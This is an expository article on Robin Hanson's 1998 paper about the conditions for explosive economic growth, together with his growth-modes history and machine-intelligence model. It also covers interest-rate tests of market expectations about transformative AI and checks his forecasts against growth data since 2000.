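# Robin Hanson's "Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?" and the theory of economic growth modes

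## What the paper asked and the economics it needs

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* is a short paper on economic growth by the economist Robin Hanson, published in June 1998 in the *Journal of Transhumanism*, an online journal then a few months old. Hanson was a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time. The subtitle, *What it takes to get explosive economic growth*, describes the contents better than the title does. Hanson wanted to know what a new technology would have to do to cause explosive growth, meaning that world output grows far faster than today's roughly 3% a year. He released two related works the same year, a history of economic growth since the Stone Age and a model of machines that take over human jobs. People still cite all three in arguments about AI and the economy, often without saying which one they mean.

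Hanson's puzzle came from comparing growth rates. Over the last few centuries, world population had doubled about every 70 years, consumption per person about every 35, and scientific progress about every 15. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Many technology enthusiasts expected the economy to start growing as fast as computing power, or even faster. A similar expectation appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk from AI. According to the paper, once slow-improving human input no longer holds back production, output growth could rise toward the pace at which the world accumulates computing power, which it puts at 20 to 30% a year.

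In Hanson's account, investors supply capital and technology creates the demand for it. The supply curve has a flat stretch, where better technology mostly raises saving, and a steep stretch, where it can raise growth enormously. To move the world quickly from the flat stretch to the steep one, a single technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment people still make, so it would have to improve nearly every kind of capital at once. Hanson found it hard to see how any one technology could do this, but thought that all new technologies together might do so in roughly a century and a half.

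### Growth, capital and patience

A growth rate is the percentage by which something increases in a year. Each year's gain enlarges the base for the next, so modest differences in the rate become very large differences in the result over time. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage. This rule becomes less accurate at high rates. For 30% it gives 2.3 years, while the true figure is 2.6.

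| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 35 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (consumption per person in 1998) | 35 years | 2 |
| 4% | 18 years | 4 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 9,700 |
| 41% (computing power in 1998) | 2 years | about 185,000 |

If annual growth rose from 2% to 4%, people would be four times as rich after 35 years instead of twice as rich, which is a big change but a recognizable one. At 30% they would be nearly ten thousand times as rich, and it is not obvious what that would look like.

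Long-term growth needs capital, a word Hanson uses broadly to mean anything that helps make what people want. A factory, the skill a musician uses to give a concert, and the knowledge gained from research are all capital. Some of the world's capital makes things for people to consume, and the rest makes more capital. The savings rate is the share of capital used to make more capital, and the rate of return is how fast that share produces new capital.

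If a world has 100 units of capital and uses 34 of them to make more capital at a return of 10% a year, it gains 3.4 units in a year, so its capital stock grows by 3.4%. These figures are Hanson's rough estimates for 1995, when population was growing by 1.4% a year and consumption per person by 2%. To get them, he assumed that investors keep half of what their projects yield, a fraction he admits is somewhat arbitrary. If people stopped consuming altogether and used all 100 units to make capital, growth would rise to 10%, the most possible at that return. Growth of 30% would therefore require a higher return.

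Whether people will save at a given return depends on how much they discount the future, meaning how much less they value a benefit for arriving later. Hanson takes a typical discount rate of about 3% a year. At that rate, $100 is worth about $50 today if it arrives in 23 years, and about $25 if it arrives in 46. Ignoring risk and rising incomes, an investment returning 2% would be a bad deal for someone with that rate, and one returning 5% would be a good deal. Hanson thinks evolution set this rate, because a child carries half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for the child a generation from now about half as much as resources in hand. If that is right, patience will not change much as technology improves, which the paper's whole argument relies on.

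### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Everything in the table above is exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. Suppose the first doubling takes 40 years, the second 20, the third 10, and so on. The total time stays below 80 years no matter how many doublings occur, so the quantity passes every finite size before year 80.

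Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, uses 2^t as an example of exponential growth and 1/(1−t) as an example of hyperbolic growth. Both equal 1 at t = 0. At t = 0.9 the exponential is 1.87 and the hyperbola is 10. At t = 0.99 they are 1.99 and 100, and at t = 1 the exponential is 2 while the hyperbola has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the technological sense of the word still carries some of that meaning.

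Both curves follow the same general rule, in which a thing of size A grows by k·A^r per year, where k and r are constants. If r is exactly 1, doubling the size doubles the yearly gain, and growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the gain, and the curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this formula leaves out a case. If the yearly gain is A·log(A), growth eventually outruns every exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Evidence that growth is faster than exponential therefore does not establish that it will become infinite by a certain date.

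Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models does. The usual view is that a hyperbola may fit well for a while, until something the model leaves out takes over. Hanson recalls a famous cautionary case in his history of growth, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to human population and published the result in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The number of people was to become infinite on that date, which passed last month.

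Hanson's June paper does not rely on hyperbolic growth. The one curve in it that rises to infinity is the supply curve of capital, which shows the return that investors would demand as saving approaches a limit. Hanson marked a few dates along the curve to show roughly where the world economy has been, but its axes are saving and return, not time, and nothing in it makes output infinite.

### Which singularity

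Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and progress that becomes infinite in finite time (which, Sandberg adds, few if any find plausible). Hanson's June 1998 definition is narrower than most of these and easier to check. To him, an economic singularity is a period in which consumption per person grows much faster than people discount the future, and so well above 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year, for example, would multiply consumption per person about 700 times in 25 years.

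An intelligence explosion is a different idea, described by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, provides a template that covers both ideas. A singularity hypothesis predicts that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will cause a fundamental break in human history. The quantity is intelligence in Good's version and consumption per person in Hanson's.

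Either could happen without the other. A very large number of cheap machines, none smarter than a competent accountant, might make consumption soar. A brilliant machine might also spend years improving itself without much raising the return on a new warehouse or a nursing school. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, insists on the distinction and remarks that even Hanson's model of machine workers contains no agent smarter than the smartest human. The June paper is further still from Good's idea because it contains no artificial intelligence. Computers appear mainly as an example of a technology that other inputs hold back. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, is therefore wrong to credit the June paper with economic tools for analyzing a singularity "resulting in fast intelligence explosion".

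Hanson later used the word "singularity" differently, which adds to the confusion. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he applies it to any sudden jump from one era's growth rate to the next, including those brought by farming and industry, and says that another is "perhaps just around the corner". The phrase is nearly the title of the 1998 paper, but the word has a different meaning and the answer is much more confident.

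### Three works from 1998

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the *Journal of Transhumanism* early in 1998 for work that mainstream journals would find too speculative. Hanson's own copy of the June paper is dated 30 March, and the journal received it on 10 April. On 14 June Bostrom (1998), in *Volume 2 of the JTH!*, announced the paper's release and asked for open peer commentary. The paper now circulates under two journal names because the journal became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as the journal is now called, dates the first renaming to November 2004. That must be wrong, because Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, announced it as editor in July 2001. Hanson lists the paper in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

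The history of growth is harder to date. Hanson gives 11 September 1998 for its first version, but on 5 June, nine days before Bostrom's announcement, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had already told a mailing list about a web page with the central idea, that the world economy has grown in a sequence of exponential modes. That notice said the economy might move to a faster mode within about 50 years and then double every four years, or possibly every month. Within nine days, readers could therefore find two Hanson forecasts of a fast economy, one in a century and a half and the other in 50 years. The longer forecast extends a slow rise in saving since 1750, while the shorter one assumes that past jumps in the growth rate will repeat.

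The third work grew out of a public debate Hanson ran in September on the singularity idea of Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the term. A week after the debate closed, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, called the historical trend the strongest case so far for "something like a 'singularity'", but wanted a theory to go with it. The post sketches a theory in which human labor can grow only as fast as the population, and AIs or "uploads" (computer simulations of particular human brains) would remove that limit. Three days later, on 30 September, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal model. A later version is titled *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

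| | June 1998 paper | History of growth | Machine intelligence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public | 14 June 1998 | Web notice 5 June; "first version" 11 September 1998 | 30 September 1998 |
| Subject | Supply and demand of investment capital | World product (the value of all that the world produces in a year) over two million years | An economy in which machines can do human jobs |
| "Mode" | A stretch of the capital supply curve | An era with a steady growth rate | No modes |
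| Main result | Fast mode possible in about 150 years | A new era within a century, perhaps doubling in weeks (2000 revision) | Growth of 45% a year instead of 4.3% |

The June paper contains neither of the other two columns. Its only historical evidence is a table of four dates from 1750 to 1995, which leaves out hunting and early farming, and it has no model of machines replacing labor. Hanson treats skilled labor as another scarce input, and he uses the cost of training professionals as his example of a bottleneck on what computers can contribute.

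"Mode" is the most confusing term, because Hanson used it for two things in the same year. In the June paper, the slow and fast modes are the flat and steep stretches of one supply curve. The modes in the history are the eras of hunting, farming and industry. The industrial revolution is therefore one of the very few changes of mode in the history, but in the June paper the world stayed in the slow mode throughout it.

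Citations add to the confusion because "Hanson 1998" can mean any of the three papers. The machine intelligence paper and the history each use it to cite the other, while Kendiukhov uses it for the June paper, which neither of the other two cites. Some later authors distinguish the works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the history as Hanson 2000 for the long-run trend, and the machine intelligence paper as Hanson 2001 for what follows if machines can replace workers.

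Mixing them up matters because the June paper mostly lists reasons for doubt, while the other two make very fast growth look likely, or at least easy to model. In 2004 Hanson combined the history and the machine model in a popular essay and left the June paper off its reading list. When Hal Finney (2004) reposted the essay to a mailing list, he pointed out that the June paper had called it unlikely that a single new technology could quickly push the economy into very fast growth, yet Hanson was now predicting that uploads or some other computer technology would do just that. The two positions may be consistent if cheap machine labor is the rare technology that improves almost everything at once, but that argument is not in the June paper.

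## The theoretical argument: when capital markets allow explosive growth

Hanson put the mathematics of the June 1998 paper in an appendix. The model treats the world as one economy with one generic kind of capital and uses eight quantities. One of them concerns the marginal project, the investment with the lowest expected return among those people undertake.

| Symbol | Meaning | Hanson's value for 1995 |
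|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly growth of consumption per person | 2% |
| n | Yearly population growth | 1.4% |
| p | Discount rate | 3% |
| a | Risk aversion: how fast extra money loses value to people as they get richer | 1 |
| r | Market return, which investors receive | 5% |
| A | Total return on the marginal project, including what other people gain from it | 10% |
| i | Internality, the investor's share of that total return | 0.5 |
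| s | Savings rate, the share of capital that makes more capital | 0.34 |

The supply equation is r = p + a·g, where r is the return investors require, p is their discount rate, g is the growth they expect in consumption per person, and a sets how much extra return they require for each point of growth. Investors require more when they expect faster growth because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then. At a = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar to them. Hanson thinks natural selection favored roughly this attitude, as it favored the 3% discount rate. With consumption per person growing by 2% a year, investors require a return of 3% + 2% = 5%.

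The demand equation, A = A(s), means only that the return on the marginal project depends on how much people invest. If people rank every project that current technology allows from best to worst, then invest a fraction s of the world's capital in them, starting with the best, A(s) is the return on the last project they fund. Technology enters the model only through this function, which Hanson never specifies. He calls the demand lines in his figure fictitious.

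In the rental equation, r = i·A, i is the investor's share of the total return. A firm that develops a new process, for example, keeps part of the gain, and the rivals who copy it get the rest. A value of i above 1 would mean that investors gain partly at other people's expense, as when a new trawler mostly catches fish that other boats would have caught.

The last equation, g + n = s·A, uses the same accounting as the earlier example of 100 units of capital, where 0.34 × 10% gave growth of 3.4%.

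To combine them, set the two expressions for r equal, so that i·A = p + a·g. The accounting equation gives g = s·A − n. Putting that in for g yields i·A = p + a·s·A − a·n, and collecting the terms in A gives

A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s)

The right-hand side is the supply curve of capital. It gives the total return that the marginal project must offer before people will invest a fraction s of their capital, and it contains no technology term. The economy settles where this curve meets A(s).

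With Hanson's values the top of the fraction stays at 1.6%, while the bottom shrinks toward zero as s approaches i/a, here 0.5.

| Savings rate s | Total return A | Market return r | Total growth g + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 0.34 | 10% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 16% | 14.4% |
| 0.49 | 160% | 80% | 78.4% |

Raising the fraction of capital that people save from zero to a third takes less than seven percentage points of extra return, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.49 takes 128 points. This difference separates the slow growth mode from the fast one. Near 0.5, people already save nearly as much as they ever will, so better technology can only lead to higher returns and faster growth.

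The printed appendix contains two slips. It gives the condition for this curve as p < a·n, but the condition must be p > a·n, because otherwise A would be negative wherever s is below i/a. The main text confirms the correction, since Hanson writes there that the curve keeps its shape if population growth stays below twice its current rate, or just under 3% (2 × 1.4%). The appendix also prints the formula for g as s·(p − n)/(i − a·s), but with the 1995 values this gives 3.4%, which is g + n. The correct formula is (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s). Neither slip changes the conclusion, since growth still goes to infinity at the same savings rate.

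### The three conditions

Hanson concludes from the model that, with a = 1, explosive growth requires investments to help people other than the investor on balance (i below 1), saving to be "carefully balanced" near i, and the marginal project to earn a very high return.

The requirement on i follows because the savings rate cannot exceed 100%. If i were 1.2, the steep part of the supply curve would lie near a savings rate of 120%, and even at 100% saving the curve would reach total growth of only 8%.

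The saving requirement doesn't depend on a further coincidence, because investors with ordinary preferences save a share close to i once returns are high. Rearranging the supply curve for a = 1 gives s = i − (p − n)/A, so s is 0.34 when A is 10% and 0.49 when A is 160%. By the same algebra, total growth equals the market return minus 1.6 percentage points, which can be checked against the last two columns of the table above.

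The requirement about returns is therefore the demanding one. With about half the world's capital already used to make more capital, the worst project anyone undertakes must still return far more than 3% a year. The figure of "about half" is also uncertain because it depends on i, and Hanson calls the ignorance about i a cause for concern. The paper offers only one loose check. If 5% of capital wears out each year, his values imply a gross savings rate of 56%, which he thinks roughly fits standard estimates.

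### Why one technology is unlikely to be enough

The argument so far has a gap. The marginal project earns about the market return, but the best projects could earn vastly more. A good enough technology might supply enough of those projects to make the economy grow quickly without changing the marginal return.

Hanson's answer is that competition among investors uses up the excess. Hardly anyone owns the long-term right to carry out a future project, such as developing a new kind of car or colonizing the moon. Suppose a project would return 2% if someone tried it today, and each year of technical progress adds a point. If the market return is 5%, somebody will start in year three. The project would return 15% in year thirteen, but a firm that waits that long will find that a rival has already done it. In 1998, Microsoft had many very profitable investments available because it owned the dominant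 operating system. But several companies had earlier competed for that position, and they spent more on competing because dominance would be so profitable.

An anticipated technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may therefore not change growth at all. Growth in the slow mode depends instead on how many projects are good enough to attract investors, including those at the bottom of the list. The argument is weaker for an unexpected breakthrough, after which many projects would pay more than the market return until competitors caught up. Hanson's wording allows for this. The argument also assumes that anyone can compete, which is doubtful where one firm controls an input that every entrant needs.

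A technology broad enough to lift the bottom of the list still faces bottlenecks, inputs that improve more slowly than the others and so limit total output. Production takes land, energy, specialized workers, machines, distribution, places to dump waste, courts and regulatory approval, and making one of these far better usually improves the final output only a little. In 1998, computer hardware was getting cheaper very fast, but training people who understood both computers and the business using them was not. Hanson thinks even free electricity generation would make only a minor difference in the short term, because consumers pay mostly to transport power, not to generate it. Time can be a bottleneck too, since an economy full of fast computers need not double as fast as the computers do if it still has to wait for slower physical processes.

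Bottlenecks matter more to the model than their place in the paper suggests, because they determine how steeply A(s) falls as people invest more. If A(s) did not fall at all, a technology that doubled the total return from 10% to 20% would raise total growth from 3.4% to 8.4%, and the slow mode would not be especially slow. Hanson's claim that better technology at first mainly raises saving therefore holds only if returns drop sharply as people invest more. He supports this sharp drop with examples rather than deriving it from the equations, and later economists have built it into formal models of "weak links".

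Hanson does not rule out that one technology could quickly push the world into the fast mode, but he thought nothing invented by the time he wrote had met the conditions. He writes that anyone who expects a particular technology to do this should explain in standard economic terms why it would raise returns on nearly every form of capital.

### The forecast for 2150

Hanson's alternative is that all new technologies together could slowly move the economy up the supply curve. To see how far it had moved, Hanson calculated s/i, which is saving as a fraction of its limit when a = 1, from growth figures for four dates. The first four rows below are Hanson's. The last row applies the same method to 2024, using the World Bank's *Population Growth for World* (2025) and, as a stand-in for consumption, its *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2025).

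| Year | Countries in the data | g | n | r | s/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | more than 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |
| 2024 | World total | 1.9% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 58% |

From 1750 to 1995, s/i rose by a little over 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, rising another 32 points would take about 150 years, which is why Hanson gives a date of about 2150 for saving to reach "near 100%" of its limit. With population growth below 3%, reaching exactly 100% would require infinite growth.

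The numbers in this column are calculated from growth rates, not from measured saving. Dividing the accounting equation by the rental equation gives s/i = (g + n)/r, in which population growth appears directly. The supply equation gives r, so the 1995 figure is 3.4/5 = 68%.

The trend has reversed, mainly because population growth has slowed. On Hanson's line, s/i should have reached about 74% by 2024, but it was 58%. It would have been 67% if population had still been growing by 1.4% a year, so slower population growth explains nearly all of the fall since 1995. The decline probably began well before Hanson wrote. In the late 1960s population was growing by about 2.1% a year, which together with 2% growth per person would put s/i at 82%. Recent figures don't suggest a recovery. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) estimates that world output grew by 2.9% in 2025 and forecasts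 growth of 2.5% for 2026. With population growing by about 0.9%, s/i would be 58% in 2025 and 54% in 2026.

In the model, growth of 30% per person requires a market return of 33% whatever the population does, so the fall does not mean that explosive growth has become harder to reach. But it does show that s/i was a poor quantity to extrapolate. The market return in the same table rose from 3% to 5% over 245 years, also in a fairly straight line, and at that pace it would take more than 3,000 years to reach 33%. Extrapolating two columns calculated from the same data gives dates millennia apart, so there is little reason to believe in 2150.

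### What interest rates suggest about expectations

The supply equation also implies that if investors expected explosive growth, they would already be demanding very high returns on long-term loans, and this can be tested now.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in a forum post at the start of 2023 and developed it in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their equation, known to economists as the Ramsey rule, has the same form as Hanson's. With a discount rate of 1% and a = 1, an expected rise in growth from 2% to 30% would lift the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, from 3% to 31%. Expecting AI to wipe out humanity would also raise it, since people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. The real rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

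Investors can't be certain about AI, so the post's model uses probabilities. It takes the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which start at 2% and rise to 4%. It assumes that such AI has a 15% chance of causing human extinction and otherwise leads to 30% growth. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% in a world where transformative AI never arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would add 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13.

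The differences are more informative than the levels because Hanson explicitly defines r as the market return, not the riskless interest rate, whereas this test uses government bonds, which normally pay much less. The 2.8% for a world without AI was already well above what bonds were paying. Chow and colleagues show that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada came before faster growth, and they find a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. This supports the idea that rates rise with expected growth, but none of the evidence comes from an economy growing at anything like 30%.

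Long-term rates have since gone up. In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. The increase since the end of 2022 is about what the 2023 model would produce for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 if nothing else had changed. But Halperin thinks the fight against inflation probably explains most of the rise since the pandemic, and that AI companies borrowing to build data centers have probably added to it. In his view, rates can show that markets don't expect growth of 10% or 30% any time soon, but they can't reliably show whether markets expect 5% rather than today's 2 or 3%.

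The main objection, from Decker (2025) in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, is that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If money in 2045 can buy extra decades of healthy life, a dollar might be worth more then than now, even to someone much richer. People would then save more, and interest rates could fall as advanced AI approached. The supply equation leaves this out because, in it, extra consumption loses value at a fixed rate as people get richer.

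The objection is sound in principle, but for explosive growth the effect would have to be enormous. Twenty-five years of 30% growth would make people 700 times richer and, with a = 1, they would value an extra dollar about a 700th as much. New goods would have to make that dollar more than 400 times as valuable as it would otherwise be to keep interest rates where 2% growth would put them. The effect needed at 4 or 5% growth is much smaller, so the objection is most persuasive in the range where Halperin already considers the test weak.

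Some market data move in the direction Decker suggests. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around AI model releases, and its July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the direction a puzzle because the Ramsey rule predicts the opposite.

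Better future goods are only one possible explanation. Investors may have concluded that extinction was less likely, or that growth would be slower. Kung and Paron question the slower-growth explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi credit them with the idea that good news about AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. The gains from AI might also go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe assets.

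Unequal gains do not always push interest rates down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models a world in which each household's share of the income from AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and finds that rates rise well before then. Chow and colleagues had replied to the inequality objection in 2023 that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices. If the wealthy expected to become much richer, they would be reluctant to save, which would still push rates up. Because economic models disagree about the direction of the effect, a move of a tenth of a percentage point after an AI model release is weak evidence of whether investors expect faster or slower growth. An expectation of 30% growth within a few years would be much easier to detect, because in Hanson's equation it adds 28 percentage points to the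 return investors demand.

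## The historical evidence: hunting, farming and industry as growth modes

Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and few people before the industrial revolution expected growth to speed up. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson asked instead how often and by how much growth had sped up in the past. A mode in this paper is a historical era, not a stretch of a supply curve.

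The data are 54 estimates of world product over two million years. Most come from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who in 1998 estimated output from population. People lived near subsistence for most of history, so output roughly tracked population. Hanson kept DeLong's series back to 10,000 BC. DeLong's figures for earlier dates relied on forty-year-old speculation by a single author. Hanson replaced these with only two newer population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

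Finney (2000), commenting on a March draft that used the older figures, quoted a table in which hunting had a doubling time of 130,000 years and followed an even slower mode with a doubling time of 1.4 million years. With the new figures, the slower mode disappeared and hunting's doubling time rose to 224,000 years, while the numbers for farming and industry hardly changed.

### The two fits

Hanson fitted the May 2000 data in two ways. One adds four exponential curves together, and the other, which he preferred, joins three curves with a more flexible formula. The dates show when each curve becomes the largest.

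| Mode | Four curves added | Three curves joined |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Doubles every 230,000 years | Doubles every 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| No clear meaning | 58 years, from 1730 | |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

The 58-year curve seems to be there only because a plain sum switches from farming to industry too abruptly. To allow slower switches, Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The growth rate of the combination is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. At a = 1 the weights are simply the sizes of the two modes, which gives the plain sum. When a is large, the bigger mode gets nearly all the weight, so growth jumps as soon as the new mode overtakes the old. When a is close to zero, the weights stay nearly equal even if one mode is much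 bigger, and growth changes very gradually. (Hanson writes that at a = 0 the two growth rates add up, but with this formula they average.)

The fitted value is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming competing with hunting for land and labor, while farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms. With these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate, which is fewer than three doublings at the farming rate. The same part of the change to industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, which is 68 doublings at the full industrial rate. With a plain sum, it would have taken 40 years.

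In Hanson's preferred fit, the industrial revolution was only about half finished in 2000. Finney found this puzzling because it seemed to mean that farming still produced more than industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years when the stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double. Hanson (2000) replied that growth in the middle of a transition is only half its final rate, so the 15-year doubling of recent decades was consistent with the fit. He added that much of the modern economy outside farming would have to count as part of the "old" mode. This makes the figures consistent, but the labels "farming" and "industry" then have little to do with actual farms and factories.

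In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson describes the same three modes but writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" another mode. His 2004 essay still gives doubling times of about 225,000, 900 and six years.

### From past speed-ups to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth about as much as earlier modes had. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each past speed-up gives a forecast of the next mode's doubling time.

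| Change | Doubling time before and after | Speed-up | 6.3 years divided by the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 34 million to 224,000 years | 152 times | 2.2 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 224,000 to 909 years | 246 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 to 6.3 years | 144 times | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson's own figures, presumably from less rounded inputs, are 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow about seven million times larger in a year. The precision of the estimate, which he called remarkable, comes largely from choices he made along the way. The top row compares hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years, which he admits is not directly comparable with world product. In the March draft, the step between the two slowest modes was only a tenfold speed-up, which would have given a next doubling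 time of about seven months. The fit with four curves splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps, so its forecasts run from 0.05 to 4 years, close to the range of one month to four years that Hanson had announced in June 1998.

The estimated dates for the next mode vary even more. If world product grows as much under industry as it did under hunting or farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing industry with the era of brain growth gives 2072. Hanson also counted only the doublings that happened while a mode was the largest, which gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The fit with four curves gives dates from 1963 to 2162.

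The growth curves don't explain why a faster mode would appear. Hanson suggested that each mode can start only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, as farming may have needed enough hunters living close together. He also proposed that modern growth comes from networks of specialists sharing knowledge. His evidence, which he considered weak, was that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took about a century to double.

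The transition would be fast even if it were as gradual as the industrial one. In the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, growth is 6% in 2040, a noticeable 8% in 2042, 50% in 2044 and 500% in 2046. Someone who waited for clear evidence in the growth figures would have only a few years to prepare.

The 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay gives past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and concludes that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years instead gives 9 to 38 days, so the essay seems to have combined the conclusion from one fit with the present-day doubling time from the other. It predicts the transition by around 2075 if industry doubles 16 times, as brains did. Industry had doubled 10 times by 2008, which leaves six doublings in 67 years, or one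 every 11 years. At the early 21st-century pace of one every 19 years, those six doublings would take until about 2122.

### How the forecasts have held up

Hanson tested both fits by predicting the next century's growth from only the data up to 1900. World product increased 37-fold over that century. The fit with four curves predicted a 35-fold increase. The preferred fit predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it put the arrival of industry as the largest mode in 2060, not 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

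Events since 2000 have been a harder test, because nobody could adjust the formula to fit them. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). Hanson's preferred fit implies growth by a factor of 2.7 over that period, and the four-curve fit implies a factor of 2.4. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because DeLong multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for better products. Hanson called that factor "somewhat arbitrary" in his March draft. Spread evenly over two centuries, the adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Including it would raise the actual growth factor to about 2.3, which is close to the four-curve fit but still well below Hanson's preferred one.

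Growth has also slowed, although the preferred fit implies that it should be rising, from 5.8% in 2025 toward the 11.6% a year that corresponds to a 6.3-year doubling time. The World Bank estimates growth of 2.9% for 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026. Adjusting for product quality cannot close a gap that large. The 6.3-year figure therefore looks wrong, or at least very premature, and the forecast of a doubling time in weeks is calculated from it. If the doubling time is 15 years instead, growth sped up about 60 times between farming and industry, and another speed-up of that size would shorten the doubling time to three months. That would still be an extraordinary change, so the failed forecast weakens the predicted doubling time more than the general idea of a new, faster growth mode.

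In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson wrote that his model predicts smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, without a sudden revolution in human behavior 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already contained artifacts typical of much later sites. But he assumed in the post that farming arrived about as gradually as industry, whereas the change to farming was sharp in his 2000 fit. With the industrial value of *a*, the main part of the farming transition would have taken about 60,000 years instead of 2,400. The archaeology may support the idea of modes, but if so, it contradicts one of the fitted numbers.

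A reader of that post objected on more practical grounds that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a forecast of "within a century or so", because most people who read it will die before it can be proved wrong.

### One jump, several jumps or a smooth curve

Two speed-ups in world product, or three if animal brains are included, are a very small sample. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* shows that they also fit a much smaller next speed-up. If growth sped up 250 times with farming and 60 times with industry, the speed-up may be shrinking by a factor of four each time. The next would then be 15 times, and the economy would double every year instead of every few weeks. Hanson argues in the Spectrum essay that it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns. That is a fair reason to take a large acceleration seriously,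 but it doesn't favor a doubling time of weeks over one of a year.

There may also have been no separate modes. Hanson found that a single hyperbola fit the data with an average error of 10%, against less than 2% for his exponentials, but his hyperbola went to infinity in 2004 and allowed for no random events. David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a better version in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). In his model, the growth rate of world product y is s·y^B, plus a constant and a random shock at every moment. If B is above zero, a bigger economy tends to grow faster. A plague or an early invention can change the course of later growth, and modeling such shocks makes it possible to calculate how unlikely a given outcome was. Hanson minimized squared errors but did not model chance, so his doubling times have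 no margins of error.

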